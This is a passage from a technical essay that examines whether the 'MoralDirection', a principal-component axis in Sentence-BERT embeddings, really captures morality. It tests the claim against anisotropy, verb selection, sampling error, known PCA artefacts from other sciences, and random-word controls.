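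Timkey and van Schijndel studied vectors of individual words, and sentence encoders have usually had further training that changes the geometry. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 encoders on sentences from seven datasets. One of the measures is the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the data really use. If the eigenvalues are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the usual formula for the effective number of directions is

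D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

which is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none. D also limits the variance share s of the first component. The squared shares of all the components add up to 1/D, and s² can't exceed that total, so s is at most 1/√D. The last two columns of this table apply these formulas to Parupudi's rounded figures.

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Effective directions | Highest possible share for the first component |
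|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 2 | about 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 | 16 | 25% |
| BERT-base | 0.55 | 50 | 14% |
| E5-large | 0.70 | 122 | 9% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.02 | 170 | 8% |

The two kinds of anisotropy don't always occur together. E5-large has a narrower cone than BERT-base or Mistral-7B, but after the mean is subtracted, its variance is spread much more evenly than theirs. A high average cosine in an encoder is therefore no reason to expect a large first component after centring.

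The last two encoders in the table had the same kind of training as Sentence-BERT. Parupudi did not test the Sentence-BERT version of BERT-large used for the MoralDirection, so its ceiling is a guess, but it is probably near 10 per cent for varied sentences. The first component's share could well be higher for templated verbs, because sixty-four questions that differ in one word have fewer ways to vary than sentences on many subjects. Averaging over ten templates also cancels some of the quirks of individual questions, so whatever is consistent across templates accounts for a larger share of the variance. When Schramowski and colleagues drew verbs at random, the first component explained 14.73 per cent of the variance on average, about six times the noise figure.

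This background seems to be an artefact worth removing in some encoders but not in others. When Parupudi removed the top ten components from nine encoders with concentrated variance, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgements and other labels of sentence similarity, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing ten random directions had little effect. In ten encoders with well-spread variance, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, so those components held some useful information about meaning. Ren and colleagues found that full whitening, which rescales every component to equal variance, made all five models they tested perform worse. In an encoder trained for sentence similarity, then, a large component is more likely to reflect meaning than a quirk of the network, although that meaning need not be moral.

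Larger and newer models are not reliably less anisotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six large language models, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, has about sixty times the anisotropy of the next highest. Repeating the moral analysis on such a model would require a separate baseline, because a first component of 25 per cent could be very unusual in one encoder and ordinary in another.

The wording of the input also affects how evenly the variance is spread across directions. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave 10,000 Wikipedia texts to encoders that accept an instruction along with the text. They measured evenness with IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and close to 0 when a few directions hold most of it. For the encoder gte-Qwen2, IsoScore was 0.078 with instructions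 for judging similarity and 0.005 with instructions for classification. The texts were the same, so the change of instruction alone concentrated the variance in fewer directions.

Sentence-BERT was not trained to follow instructions, but the question templates could have a weaker effect of the same kind. This would increase the first component's share of the variance for both random and chosen verbs.

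Finally, anisotropy may have affected the choice of verbs. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) warns that anisotropy can compress or inflate scores based on differences between cosines, and the ranking that supplied the seed verbs used such a score. The effect was probably small, because the ranking used Word2Vec, where Timkey and van Schijndel found no dominant coordinates.

### Picking verbs from the extremes

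Selection can raise a variance share without any change to the encoder. Suppose that some attribute, such as pleasantness, lies along one axis and accounts for a share v of the variance among ordinary verbs. Someone then chooses verbs so that the variance along this axis is k times as large, and the variance in all other directions stays the same. If the original total is 1, the new variance along the axis is kv and the new total is 1 − v + kv. The attribute's new share is therefore

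kv / (1 − v + kv).

With v = 0.147, doubling the variance along the axis (k = 2) raises its share of the total to 0.294/1.147, or 25.6 per cent. If the first component of random verbs were the same axis, this doubling would fully account for the published figure.

k can reach 2 without extreme verbs. Suppose the attribute is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and someone takes only verbs above a cut-off z, which a proportion q of verbs exceed. The selected verbs' average squared distance from the centre is 1 + zφ(z)/q, where φ is the height of the normal curve. For the top eighth, z is 1.15 and the average is 2.9, and the bottom eighth gives the same average. If 48 of the 64 seed verbs come from these two groups and the other 16 are at the centre, k is 2.9 × 48/64, or about 2.2, which would raise 14.7 per cent to 27 per cent. If the 48 verbs come from the top and bottom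 sevenths instead, k is almost exactly 2.

The requirements rise quickly as the encoder represents an attribute less strongly. This table gives the k needed to reach 25.64 per cent and how far from the centre the 48 pleasant and unpleasant verbs would have to be.

| Share among ordinary verbs | k needed | Typical distance of the chosen verbs |
|---|---|---|
| 14.7% | 2.0 | 1.6 standard deviations |
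| 10% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 34 | 6.7 |
| 0.1% (an equal share of 1,024 directions) | 353 | 22 |

Under a normal distribution, only about one verb in 370 lies more than three standard deviations from the centre, and no vocabulary is large enough to supply verbs at 6.7. Selecting words can greatly inflate an attribute that the encoder already represents well, but it can't easily create one. This gives the moral reading some support, because an encoder with no representation of anything like good and bad would not have produced this axis from any choice of real verbs.

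However, the selection behind the MoralDirection was very severe. The fifty Dos and fifty Don'ts were the top and bottom 0.25 per cent of about 20,000 ranked verbs. If the ranking scores were normally distributed and all 48 opposed seed verbs came from those tails, the variance of the scores would be about 7.3 times its ordinary value. Even an attribute that ordinarily explains 5 per cent of the variance would then explain more than 25.64 per cent.

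The multiplier in BERT must be smaller, because the ranking came from Word2Vec and the two encoders do not agree perfectly. If the ranking score and the attribute in BERT correlate at r among ordinary verbs, selection that multiplies the variance of the score by K multiplies that of the attribute by

k = 1 + r²(K − 1).

Nobody has published r for ordinary verbs, but the hundred extreme verbs allow a rough estimate. For those verbs, the ranking and Sentence-BERT's yes-or-no scores have a correlation of 0.88. Correcting for the choice of extremes, using the formula for r′ given earlier for the rating studies, lowers this to about 0.51. With K at 7.3, k is then about 2.6, and the attribute needs an ordinary share of 11 or 12 per cent to reach 25.64 per cent.

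I would not rely much on the decimals because the yes-or-no score is not the first component and the tails of the real ranking may not follow a normal distribution.

The estimate suggests that the true k is closer to 2 or 3 than to 7, and that the attribute was already among the larger ones in these embeddings.

The 14.7 per cent for random verbs is best read as an upper limit on v, because it is the share of whichever direction is largest in a random set, and the axes from random verbs predicted the human ratings moderately at best. The axis from good to bad probably has a smaller share among ordinary verbs and ranks below another direction, perhaps word frequency. If so, selection must both increase the axis's share and make it the first component. With a k of 2.6, the axis overtakes a direction with a 14.7 per cent share only if its own share before selection is above 5.6 per cent.

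The formula also assumes that selection doesn't change the variance in any other direction, which is rarely true. For normally distributed vectors, choosing extremes adds variance along the line from the average low-scoring verb to the average high-scoring one. That line includes everything that differs between the two groups. For example, *murder* and *slander* need a victim, while *smile* doesn't need another person, so the first component can include a difference in grammar as well as the difference in pleasantness. A list made up largely of violent and friendly verbs may also vary less than usual in topic, which reduces the remaining variance and raises the first component's share further.

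This arithmetic applies to any attribute, moral or not. The same selection would increase the share of pleasantness, formality or physical effort just as much if it started at the same value.

### How accurately 64 verbs locate an axis

A dominant direction in a sample may point somewhere quite different from the true one. The standard way to study this is the spiked model, in which the true variance is λ along one direction and 1 along all the others. With γ for the ratio of coordinates to points, *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the threshold at which PCA begins to find the direction:

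λ > 1 + √γ.

This is the Baik-Ben Arous-Péché threshold. Below it, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise band and, as *Sparse PCA* (2024) explains, the first component becomes perpendicular to the true direction as the data grow. PCA still returns an axis, but the axis has nothing to do with the real one. Above the threshold, the eigenvalue "pops out" of the band, in the phrase of *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), and settles near

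λ(1 + γ/(λ − 1)).

The squared cosine between the sample direction and the true one approaches

(1 − γ/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(λ − 1)).

For 63 independent points and 1,024 coordinates, γ is 16.3 and the threshold is about 5. The true direction must therefore have about five times the variance of any other, which is only 0.5 per cent of the total. Just above that level, the first component is almost useless as an estimate of the true direction. If the true share is 1 per cent, the sample direction is typically 57 degrees from the true one, and at 5 per cent it is 29 degrees away. A sample share of 25.64 per cent corresponds to a true share of about 24.4 per cent and an error of about 12 degrees.

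The error accumulates across the other 1,023 directions. Each contributes only a tiny chance tilt, but the squared tilts add up to roughly γ/λ. Doubling the number of verbs would halve this total. Real data also has no sharp boundary between recovering the true direction and losing it. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for a fixed number of points and coordinates, the chance of losing the true direction rises with the noise.

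Real embeddings break the model's assumption that all the other directions have equal variance, and this matters most when the second component is nearly as large as the first. With the older Universal Sentence Encoder, Schramowski and colleagues found that the first two components explained 12.11 and 7.86 per cent of the variance, and concluded that there was no clear single direction. By the usual large-sample approximation, sampling 64 verbs would typically turn that first component about 16 degrees towards the second. Schramowski and colleagues took BERT's larger first component as a sign that better language models have better moral directions. That may be right, but a larger share also makes an axis more stable whatever it measures, and two encoders are too few to establish a trend.

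The "true direction" in these calculations is the main axis of all the verbs that the same selection would pick, so an axis can clear the threshold by a wide margin without being moral. The calculations do help to interpret the correlation of 0.92 between the original axis and the one from 64 different verbs. If both lists had the same true axis, two sample directions that were each 12 degrees off would have a cosine of about 0.95. So if the 0.92 compares the coordinates of the two directions, sampling error accounts for most of the disagreement.

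If the 0.92 instead compares scores, it would suggest that the two lists have slightly different axes, and that the choice of verbs affects the direction as well as its share of the variance. A 12-degree tilt spread over a thousand directions hardly affects the scores of new phrases, because the phrases vary so little along each of those directions. Two lists with the same true axis should therefore give scores that correlate above 0.99 across phrases as varied as the seed verbs.

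## Artefacts documented in other sciences

Neuroscientists, geneticists and climate scientists have used PCA on data whose origins they understand much better than anyone understands BERT's vectors, and some of the patterns they found were produced by the method. The most striking cases involve time series and maps, in which each measurement resembles its neighbours. Such artefacts can't explain why *kill* and *hug* lie at opposite ends of an axis. Some less dramatic problems can also affect a list of verbs, especially second components that are curved functions of the first and axes that change direction when the sample's make-up changes.

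PCA is vulnerable to such problems partly because it uses only the means and covariances of the data. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, illustrate this with three data sets that have the same principal components: a single oval cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur. Similarly, verbs spread smoothly along a scale and verbs split into two separate groups could have the same covariances and therefore the same first component.

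### Waves in smooth data

Dyer and Kording were commenting on a 2023 paper by Shinn about phantom oscillations, which are waves that PCA produces from data with no oscillation in them. Suppose that researchers record brain activity at many moments and that the covariance between two moments depends only on the time m between them. Call it c(m). If the record is long enough for its ends not to matter, multiplying the covariance matrix by a wave gives

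Σₛ c(t − s) cos(ωs) = λ cos(ωt), where λ = Σₘ c(m) cos(ωm).

The result is the same wave multiplied by a number, so the wave is an eigenvector regardless of what the brain was doing. In smooth data c(m) falls off slowly, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) links principal components to waves in the same way for physical systems that are statistically alike at every position on a grid.

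Small differences in timing can also produce waves. In a simplified example from *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, every neuron gives the same bell-shaped response z(t), but neuron i gives it with a strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ. Its response is then approximately

aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The second term has the shape of the bell's slope, so PCA returns a second component with that shape even though there is only one signal. In a real memory experiment, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The researchers thought these were probably artefacts, because they had pooled neurons recorded in different sessions.

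Geneticists met the same problem in maps of principal components. In many species, individuals are less genetically similar the farther apart they live. Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012), in *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, explain that this pattern alone creates periodic shapes in the maps, which researchers can mistake for traces of particular migrations. Novembre and Stephens had raised this objection to such maps in 2008.

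None of this can happen with the seed verbs. The coordinates of a BERT vector have no order in which neighbours resemble each other, so a wave cannot form across them. The order of the verbs doesn't matter either, because the covariance matrix is a sum over verbs and shuffling the list leaves it unchanged.

### Random walks that seem to have a destination

In a random walk, each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that in a long walk through a space with many more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of

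6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That comes to 61 per cent for the first component and 15 per cent for the second. Scores on the first component glide from one extreme to the other over the course of the walk, and scores on the second go out and come back. Plotting two components against each other gives a Lissajous curve, the smooth figure that two simple oscillations trace when they move at right angles. The researchers simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found excellent agreement with the predicted curves.

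This happens because random steps in so many dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. In every walk, the squared distance between two positions is therefore proportional to the number of steps between them. PCA depends only on these distances, so it returns practically the same components each time.

By the same reasoning, the first component of a walk of only 64 positions would also explain about 61 per cent of the variance. The MoralDirection's 25.64 per cent is far above chance for separate verbs, but it would be unimpressive if the data were successive states of a process. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks with a pull back towards the centre. The stronger the pull, the less each position depends on the one before, and at full strength the positions are independent draws, as in pure noise.

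*The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of a neural network's internal activity, layer by layer, in which one component grew with depth while another peaked in the middle layers and returned to its starting level. Each layer adds an update to the output of the previous one, so a random walk would produce the same picture, yet people had interpreted the components as two separate behaviours of the network. A commenter on the post warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing such curves as artefacts, since the turning point sometimes matches a real midpoint in a process that develops in stages.

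This artefact doesn't affect the MoralDirection, which comes from one vector per verb rather than from a sequence of states. It could affect a study that applied PCA to a phrase's path through the layers of an encoder or through successive stages of training.

### The arch

Shuffling the order of the positions in a random walk would not change its principal components, because the distances between them stay the same. A chain of points in which each lies close to the next is enough to produce the artefact. Verbs chosen to run in small steps from very bad to very good could form such a chain.

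Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, found a pattern of this kind in American politics. They measured how often each pair among 401 members of the 2005 House of Representatives disagreed over 669 votes, then mapped the members with multidimensional scaling, a relative of PCA that starts from distances. Each party's members lay along a horseshoe-shaped curve, and PCA on the votes themselves gave a similar picture.

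Their explanation assumes that politicians lie on a single line from left to right, and that each bill cuts the line at a random point. Two politicians vote differently only if the cut falls between them, so the rate of disagreement measures how far apart they are on the line. The first component from PCA rises along nearly the whole scale, while the second rises and then falls. Plotting one against the other therefore gives an arch, even though the politicians lie on a straight line.

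The same model works for verbs. In this invented example, five verbs run from very bad to very good in equal steps, and each coordinate is 1 if the verb is above a certain threshold.

| Verb | Vector | Score on PC1 | Score on PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| torture | (0, 0, 0, 0) | −0.97 | 0.44 |
| insult | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| wait | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | −0.54 |
| thank | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.60 | −0.17 |
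| rescue | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.97 | 0.44 |

The mean is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The first component points along (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37) and accounts for 65 per cent of the variance. The second points along (−0.60, −0.37, 0.37, 0.60) and accounts for 18 per cent. The verbs differ in only one property, and each verb's score on the second component follows exactly from its score on the first. Yet *torture* and *rescue* are together at the top of the second axis and *wait* is at the bottom, so a researcher who plotted these scores might naturally label that axis "emotional intensity" or "moral seriousness" and publish a two-dimensional moral map.

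The two sets of scores still have a correlation of zero, because correlation only detects straight-line relationships. This weakens one check on the MoralDirection, in which the second and third components hardly correlated with human ratings. In the example, PC2 depends only on the moral grade of the verbs, yet its correlation with that grade is also zero. A better check would be to plot PC2 against the ratings and look for a bend.

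Despite the arch, the first component puts the five verbs in the right order, but the spacing between them is distorted. The steps between verbs are equal by construction, but on PC1 the two outer steps measure 0.37 and the two inner ones 0.60. A score based on PC1 would therefore understate the difference between a bad act and a terrible one. Diaconis and colleagues used distances that level off for politicians who are far apart, which makes the ends of the curve bend back. By their formula, the first component peaks about 93 per cent of the way along the scale and then falls slightly.

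The arch appears only if the vectors change in a new direction at each step along the scale. If each step from *torture* to *rescue* moved the vector the same way, the verbs would lie on a straight line and PC1 would account for all the variance. Real encoders are probably somewhere in between. One could distinguish an arch from a genuine axis of intensity by adding verbs that are intense but morally neutral, such as *sprint* and *shout*. These would score high, along with *torture* and *rescue*, if the axis reflected intensity, but low, near *wait*, if it were part of an arch.

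The seed verbs of the MoralDirection resemble two separate groups more than a single continuum. Diaconis and colleagues modelled this case as two groups in which every member of one is equally far from every member of the other. The first component then separates the groups, while the second and third each order the members of one group. On the first component, members in the middle of a group score 1 and those at either end score about 0.8. If the seed verbs fitted this model, the mildest and worst unpleasant verbs would get the same score, and only components that the MoralDirection leaves out would show which is worse. The published scores vary much more within each group than in the model, so the model fits them only roughly.

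The extra dimensions sometimes hold real information. Diaconis and colleagues compared their map with ratings from a campaign group that scored politicians on twenty selected votes. Two Republicans, Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, had the same rating because each had taken the liberal side three times, but never on the same vote, and they were far apart on the map. A single moral score could likewise hide the difference between two acts that people condemn equally for different reasons.

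### Axes that move with the sample

PCA has been fiercely disputed in population genetics, where researchers plot people by their first two components and treat distances on the plot as signs of shared ancestry. Before the dispute, *Race, genetics and pseudoscience* (2019), an explainer for general readers, warned that the distinct clusters in such plots had caused confusion. *Principal Component Analyses (PCA)-based findings in population genetic studies are highly biased* (Elhaik, 2022) went much further, arguing that between 32,000 and 216,000 genetic studies need re-evaluation.

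His main demonstration uses colours in place of populations. Red is (1, 0, 0), Green is (0, 1, 0), Blue is (0, 0, 1) and Black is (0, 0, 0), so Black is at a distance of 1 from each of the others. With equal numbers of each colour, the first two components account for 88 per cent of the variance. The plot shows Black in the middle of a triangle, 0.82 from each corner. Increasing all the sample sizes in the same proportion does not change these results.

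Elhaik then changed the sample sizes to 10 Red, 200 Green, 50 Blue and 200 Black. Black now appears almost on top of Red, at a distance of only about 0.09 on the first two components. Red and Black differ in a single coordinate, which hardly varies when only 10 of the 460 samples are Red, so that coordinate falls almost entirely in the third component, which the plot omits. Elhaik adds a satirical story in which rival research groups keep adjusting their samples and "discover" that Black descends from Red, from Green or from Blue.

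He did the same with human genomes. A well-known plot puts Africans, Europeans and East Asians at the corners of a triangle. With 5 Africans, 25 Europeans, 10 East Asians and 20 people from Oceania, the East Asians appeared to be a mixture of the other three groups. With other proportions, Europeans appeared between Africans and East Asians. Technology Networks' *Flaws in Popular Genetic Method Identified* quotes William Amos, a Cambridge professor who had no part in the study, in support. Amos thinks researchers who run PCA several times will be tempted to choose the output that makes the best story.

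Others were less persuaded. In a reply on GitHub, *Response to Elhaik (PMID 36038559)*, dshriner reworked the colour example to separate finding the components from discarding some of them. Finding the components only rotates the data, so if all three are kept, Black is still exactly 1 away from every other colour, whatever the sample sizes.

Careful sampling also helps. When Novembre and colleagues sampled evenly across Europe and chose only people whose grandparents all came from the same place, the first two components looked much like a map of the continent. Geneticists still use PCA. *A probabilistic approach to visualize the effect of missing data on PCA*, which appeared three years after Elhaik's critique, describes it as the most widely used method for reducing genetic data to a few dimensions.

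Elhaik shows that a plot of two components is a poor guide to ancestry when the sample is unbalanced. His demonstration is sound, but it doesn't support his conclusion that geneticists should stop using PCA, because PCA correctly described the variance in every one of his samples.

This problem applies to the MoralDirection too. Green can stand for violent verbs, Blue for friendly ones, Red for dishonest ones and Black for neutral ones. A seed set with very few dishonest verbs could put lying next to waiting, even if the encoder distinguished them well. A single score is more vulnerable to this than a two-dimensional plot because it discards every component except the first. The published results suggest that this did not happen to *steal*, since it scored among the violent verbs.

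Elhaik's plots did not change when he enlarged every group by the same factor. Similarly, a list of a thousand verbs in the original proportions would locate the axis more precisely, but the axis would still reflect those proportions. Measuring how much the proportions matter would require varying them, for example by replacing half of the violent verbs with verbs of fraud and betrayal.

### Components that trade places

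Two components with nearly equal variance can swap order when the data change slightly. Climate scientists see this often because they run many simulations of the same climate and analyse each one separately. *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data* (Shields, DeSantis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from winter air pressure over the North Atlantic. In a reconstruction of past weather, the second component is the East Atlantic pattern, with 14.9 per cent of the variance, and the third is the Scandinavian pattern, with 11.5 per cent. In one simulation, their order is reversed.

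Two pressure patterns in the Southern Hemisphere, whose shares of the variance differ by only one percentage point, swap places even more readily. They swapped in 93 per cent of the runs of one climate model and in none of the runs of another. Subtracting the average of all the runs, which removes their shared response to influences such as greenhouse gases, reduced the first model's rate from 93 per cent to 43 per cent. Shields and colleagues warn that the percentages depend heavily on which runs one includes.

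Climate scientists use a rule of thumb from North and colleagues (1982) to recognise near-ties. The sampling error of an eigenvalue λ is approximately

δλ ≈ λ√(2/N),

where N is the number of independent observations. If the gap to the next eigenvalue is no larger than this error, the order of the two components is unreliable, and each may be a blend of the two true patterns. The North Atlantic data cover 44 winters. If each winter counts as one observation, the error on 14.9 per cent is 3.2 points. The gap is 3.4, so a swap is not surprising.

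For the 64 seed verbs, the rule gives an error of about 4.5 points on the first component's 25.64 per cent share of the variance. The second component would need a share of roughly 21 per cent or more to put the order of the two in doubt. The order is less certain for randomly drawn verbs, because their first component averages 14.73 per cent, with an error of 2.6 points. A moral axis could be the first component in one draw, the second in another, and blended with word frequency in a third. An even blend with an unrelated direction of equal variance would reduce a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings to about 0.55. So when the first component of random verbs predicts ratings only moderately, the moral axis may be missing, or it may be a lower component or mixed with an adjacent one.

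The climate scientists' remedy is to compare several components with a reference pattern and choose the closest match. Shields and colleagues report that this usually works, although the choice sometimes depends on the measure of similarity. For verbs, the reference could be the original MoralDirection. Choosing the best match among several components also raises the agreement expected by chance. With 117 independent phrases, the best of ten unrelated components would typically have a correlation of about 0.17 with the human ratings, positive or negative. That is far below 0.78, but it matters when the claimed correlation is weak.

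Lower components also tend to be less stable. Shields and colleagues computed components for overlapping hundred-year periods of three long simulations and compared the patterns. In each simulation, at least 88 per cent of the comparisons for the first component gave a correlation above 0.8, compared with between 30 and 44 per cent for the third. A moral direction that appeared only as the third or fourth component would therefore need more checking, for instance by resampling the verbs.

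The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so averaging axes from many lists of verbs could cancel out a direction that is consistent across them. Climate scientists set the sign by looking at a chosen region of the map, and a researcher could do the same by requiring *help* to score above *harm*. Choosing the sign that agrees best with the human ratings would be a mistake, because every axis, even a meaningless one, would then have a correlation of zero or more with those ratings.

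## Controls with random, shuffled and unrelated words

Randomly drawn verbs can also produce an axis that predicts human moral ratings, though less well than the hand-picked verbs and not every time. To justify their choice of seed verbs, Schramowski and colleagues drew three sets of 64 verbs at random from the 1,000 most common in English, put them into the same ten question templates and computed the first principal component of each set.

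### Three random sets of verbs

| Seed verbs | Variance share of PC1 | Correlation of PC1 with human ratings | Seed verbs that are also main verbs of rated phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the researchers | 25.64% | 0.78 | 23 |
| Random set 1 | 14.59% | 0.64 | 0 |
| Random set 2 | 15.48% | 0.60 | 1 (*drink*) |
| Random set 3 | 14.11% | −0.01 | 1 (*kill*) |

The last column comes from a simple count of the verbs and phrases in the supplement.

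The chosen verbs give a larger first component than the random sets, and it predicts the ratings better. The original axis accounts for 61 per cent of the variation in the ratings (the squared correlation), while the random ones account for 41, 36 and 0 per cent. But the comparison favours the chosen verbs, because people rated phrases built on 23 of them. Random set 1 shares no main verb with the rated phrases, so overlap can't explain any of its 0.64 correlation with the ratings.

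The correlation of 0.64 is also hard to attribute to chance. Even if the rated phrases amount to only 24 independent items, one per verb, an unrelated axis would typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with the ratings, positive or negative. The wide spread of the rated phrases probably inflates the 0.64, as it does the original correlation, but it can't produce a correlation where there is none.

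Set 1 consists mostly of verbs like *fry*, *bounce*, *transport* and *tighten*, and nobody chose them to form two contrasting groups. If the moral axis came only from how the words were selected, the first component of these verbs should have been unrelated to moral ratings.

The result also weakens the case for a special moral axis. Only a few of the 64 verbs, such as *exploit* and *forgive*, clearly describe good or bad conduct, yet the main direction of variation across the whole set correlates fairly well with what people approve of. An axis of general desirability would explain this more easily, since many ordinary verbs differ in desirability. For example, *relieve* and *strengthen* sound better than *bother* and *drain*, although none of the four is right or wrong in itself.

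The first component of random set 3 has no correlation with the ratings, even though the set contains *kill* and *relax*, which come from opposite ends of the original list, as well as *hit*, *suffer*, *teach* and *thrive*. This counts against a possible defence of the moral reading, that a handful of morally loaded verbs is enough to align the first component with morality. It is also a problem for the valence reading, because these verbs plainly differ in pleasantness.

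The first component of set 3 may contrast verbs that belong in reports and offices (*regulate*, *estimate*, *evaluate*, *facilitate*) with verbs for physical movements (*roll*, *jump*, *throw*, *spin*), since the list has many of both, but this is only a guess. The evaluative axis could then be the second component, which has a share of 9.81 per cent, compared with 8.73 and 7.91 in the other two sets. This remains untested because Schramowski and colleagues reported how lower components correlate with the ratings only for the chosen verbs.

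A near-tie between the first two components is a less likely explanation. The first component explains 14.11 per cent of the variance, with a sampling error of about 2.5 points by the climate scientists' rule of thumb, and the gap to the second component is 4.3 points. An equal blend of the two would also have left a moderate correlation.

The random sets also help test whether the templates create the axis because their questions are about approval. All three sets used the same questions, and one produced an axis unrelated to approval, so the questions may contribute to the approval axis but are not sufficient to produce it.

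The random sets' variance shares differ by at most 1.4 percentage points, but their correlations with approval range from −0.01 to 0.64, so the variance share can't be used to tell which sets predict approval. If the axis were a fixed property of the embeddings, every set would have given much the same correlation. Anisotropy alone therefore can't explain why two of the sets predict approval.

The angle between the random axes and the MoralDirection would help show how similar they are, but Schramowski and colleagues did not report it. The published correlations are not enough to calculate it, because two sets of scores that correlate at 0.78 and 0.64 with the same ratings may correlate with each other at anything from 0.02 to 0.98. The axis from set 1 could be almost the same as the MoralDirection, or it could predict approval through quite different properties of the phrases.

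If they are the same axis, choosing verbs from the extremes could have raised its share from about 15 per cent to the published 25.64 per cent without anything specifically moral being involved. But three draws are too few to show how often ordinary verbs produce such an axis.

### Random vectors and mismatched pairs

The gender study that inspired the MoralDirection used a control that is much easier to pass. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the differences between the vectors of ten word pairs, such as *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, and scaled each difference to length 1. They ran PCA on these differences and found one dominant component. For comparison, they ran PCA on ten random unit vectors with 300 coordinates, repeated this 1,000 times and averaged the results. With random vectors, the share of the variance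 explained declined gradually from one component to the next. The first component should explain only about 14 per cent, according to the formula for pure noise.

This shows that the ten differences have something in common, but nearly any systematic relation between the words in each pair would give the same result. Bolukbasi and colleagues had better evidence that the common element was gender. They asked online workers for words that are male or female by definition, and checked whether each word lay closer to the correct member of a pair. Using one pair at a time, they classified between 75 per cent (*Mary* and *John*) and 93 per cent (*daughter* and *son*) of the words correctly. The test used words from outside the seed set, with labels fixed in advance.

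Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, used real words for their controls, comparing matched gender pairs with shuffled pairs of the same words and with random pairs. They did not release their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rewrote it and repeated the comparison on Word2Vec embeddings trained on New York Times articles. They ranked the vocabulary along the first principal component of each set of pairs and looked at the ten words at each end. Matched pairs put male words at one end and female words at the other. Shuffled pairs also put gendered words at the ends but did not separate male from female. Random pairs put no gendered words at either end.

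An invented example with two coordinates shows why the pairing matters. The first coordinate represents gender, and the second represents the difference between pronouns and nouns.

| Word | Gender | Pronoun or noun |
|---|---|---|
| she | 1 | 2 |
| he | −1 | 2 |
| mother | 1 | −2 |
| father | −1 | −2 |

The method finds the midpoint of each pair and runs PCA on the vectors from the midpoint to the two words. If *she* is paired with *he* and *mother* with *father*, these vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for both pairs, where the first coordinate is gender and the second separates pronouns from nouns. Gender therefore accounts for all the variance. If *she* is paired with *father* and *mother* with *he*, the vectors are (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, −2) and (−1, 2). The variance is then 1 along the gender coordinate and 4 along the other, so the first component separates pronouns from nouns and accounts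 for 80 per cent of the variance. Gender becomes the second component, with 20 per cent.

The real data gave similar results. On the first component from shuffled pairs, *she* and *his* ranked together at the top, although a gender axis would put them at opposite ends. Gendered words such as *her* also appeared on the second component, which did not happen with matched pairs.

The first component's share of the variance was usually much larger for matched pairs than for shuffled ones, but van der Togt and colleagues found exceptions in which shuffling made it larger. One would expect such exceptions when the pairing fails to cancel a difference larger than the intended one. In the invented example, a researcher who looked only at the 80 per cent figure could easily have mistaken another axis for the gender axis.

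It might be worth trying pairing again for the MoralDirection, although Schramowski and colleagues had difficulty with it. *Compliment* could be paired with *slander*, since both are done with words, and *hug* with *assault*, since both involve physical contact. If matched pairs like these gave a clearly larger first component than shuffled ones, that would be good evidence for a consistent difference between the better and the worse act. It would not establish that the difference is moral, because the better act in each of these pairs is also more pleasant.

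### Contrasts between unrelated groups

An axis can separate two groups of words that aren't opposites. Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 seed sets from 18 earlier studies of bias. They also generated artificial sets, each made of a random word and its four nearest neighbours in the embedding. For a pair of sets, they computed an axis, ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to it and took the difference between the sets' average ranks. They rescaled this difference to run from 0 to 1 and called it coherence.

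| First set | Second set | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| mile, miles, yards, yard, feet | example, instance, purposes, explanation, shorthand | 1.000 |
| distinctions, similarities, friction, parallels, similarity | murder, rape, manslaughter, felony, assault | 1.000 |
| Career words from an earlier study | Family words | 0.933 |
| Female words such as *sister* and *aunt* | Male words such as *brother* and *uncle* | 0.909 |
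| sticks, onions, tops, banana, mozzarella | potatoes, onions, lemon, herbs, meats | 0.552 |
| Surnames used to stand for Black people | Surnames used to stand for white people | 0.050 |

The axis between units of length and words for examples, two unrelated sets, separates its seed words better than the axis between female and male words does. The contrast in the second row has *murder*, *rape* and *assault* at one end, much like the MoralDirection, and words about similarity at the other. An analyst who saw only the violent end might well call it a moral axis.

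An axis can easily score well on coherence, because it is tested on the words that defined it. For the same reason, a plot in which the seed verbs of the MoralDirection separate neatly into Dos and Don'ts is weak evidence. The low scores are more informative. For example, the two lists of surnames both include *harris* and *robinson*, so no axis could have separated them completely.

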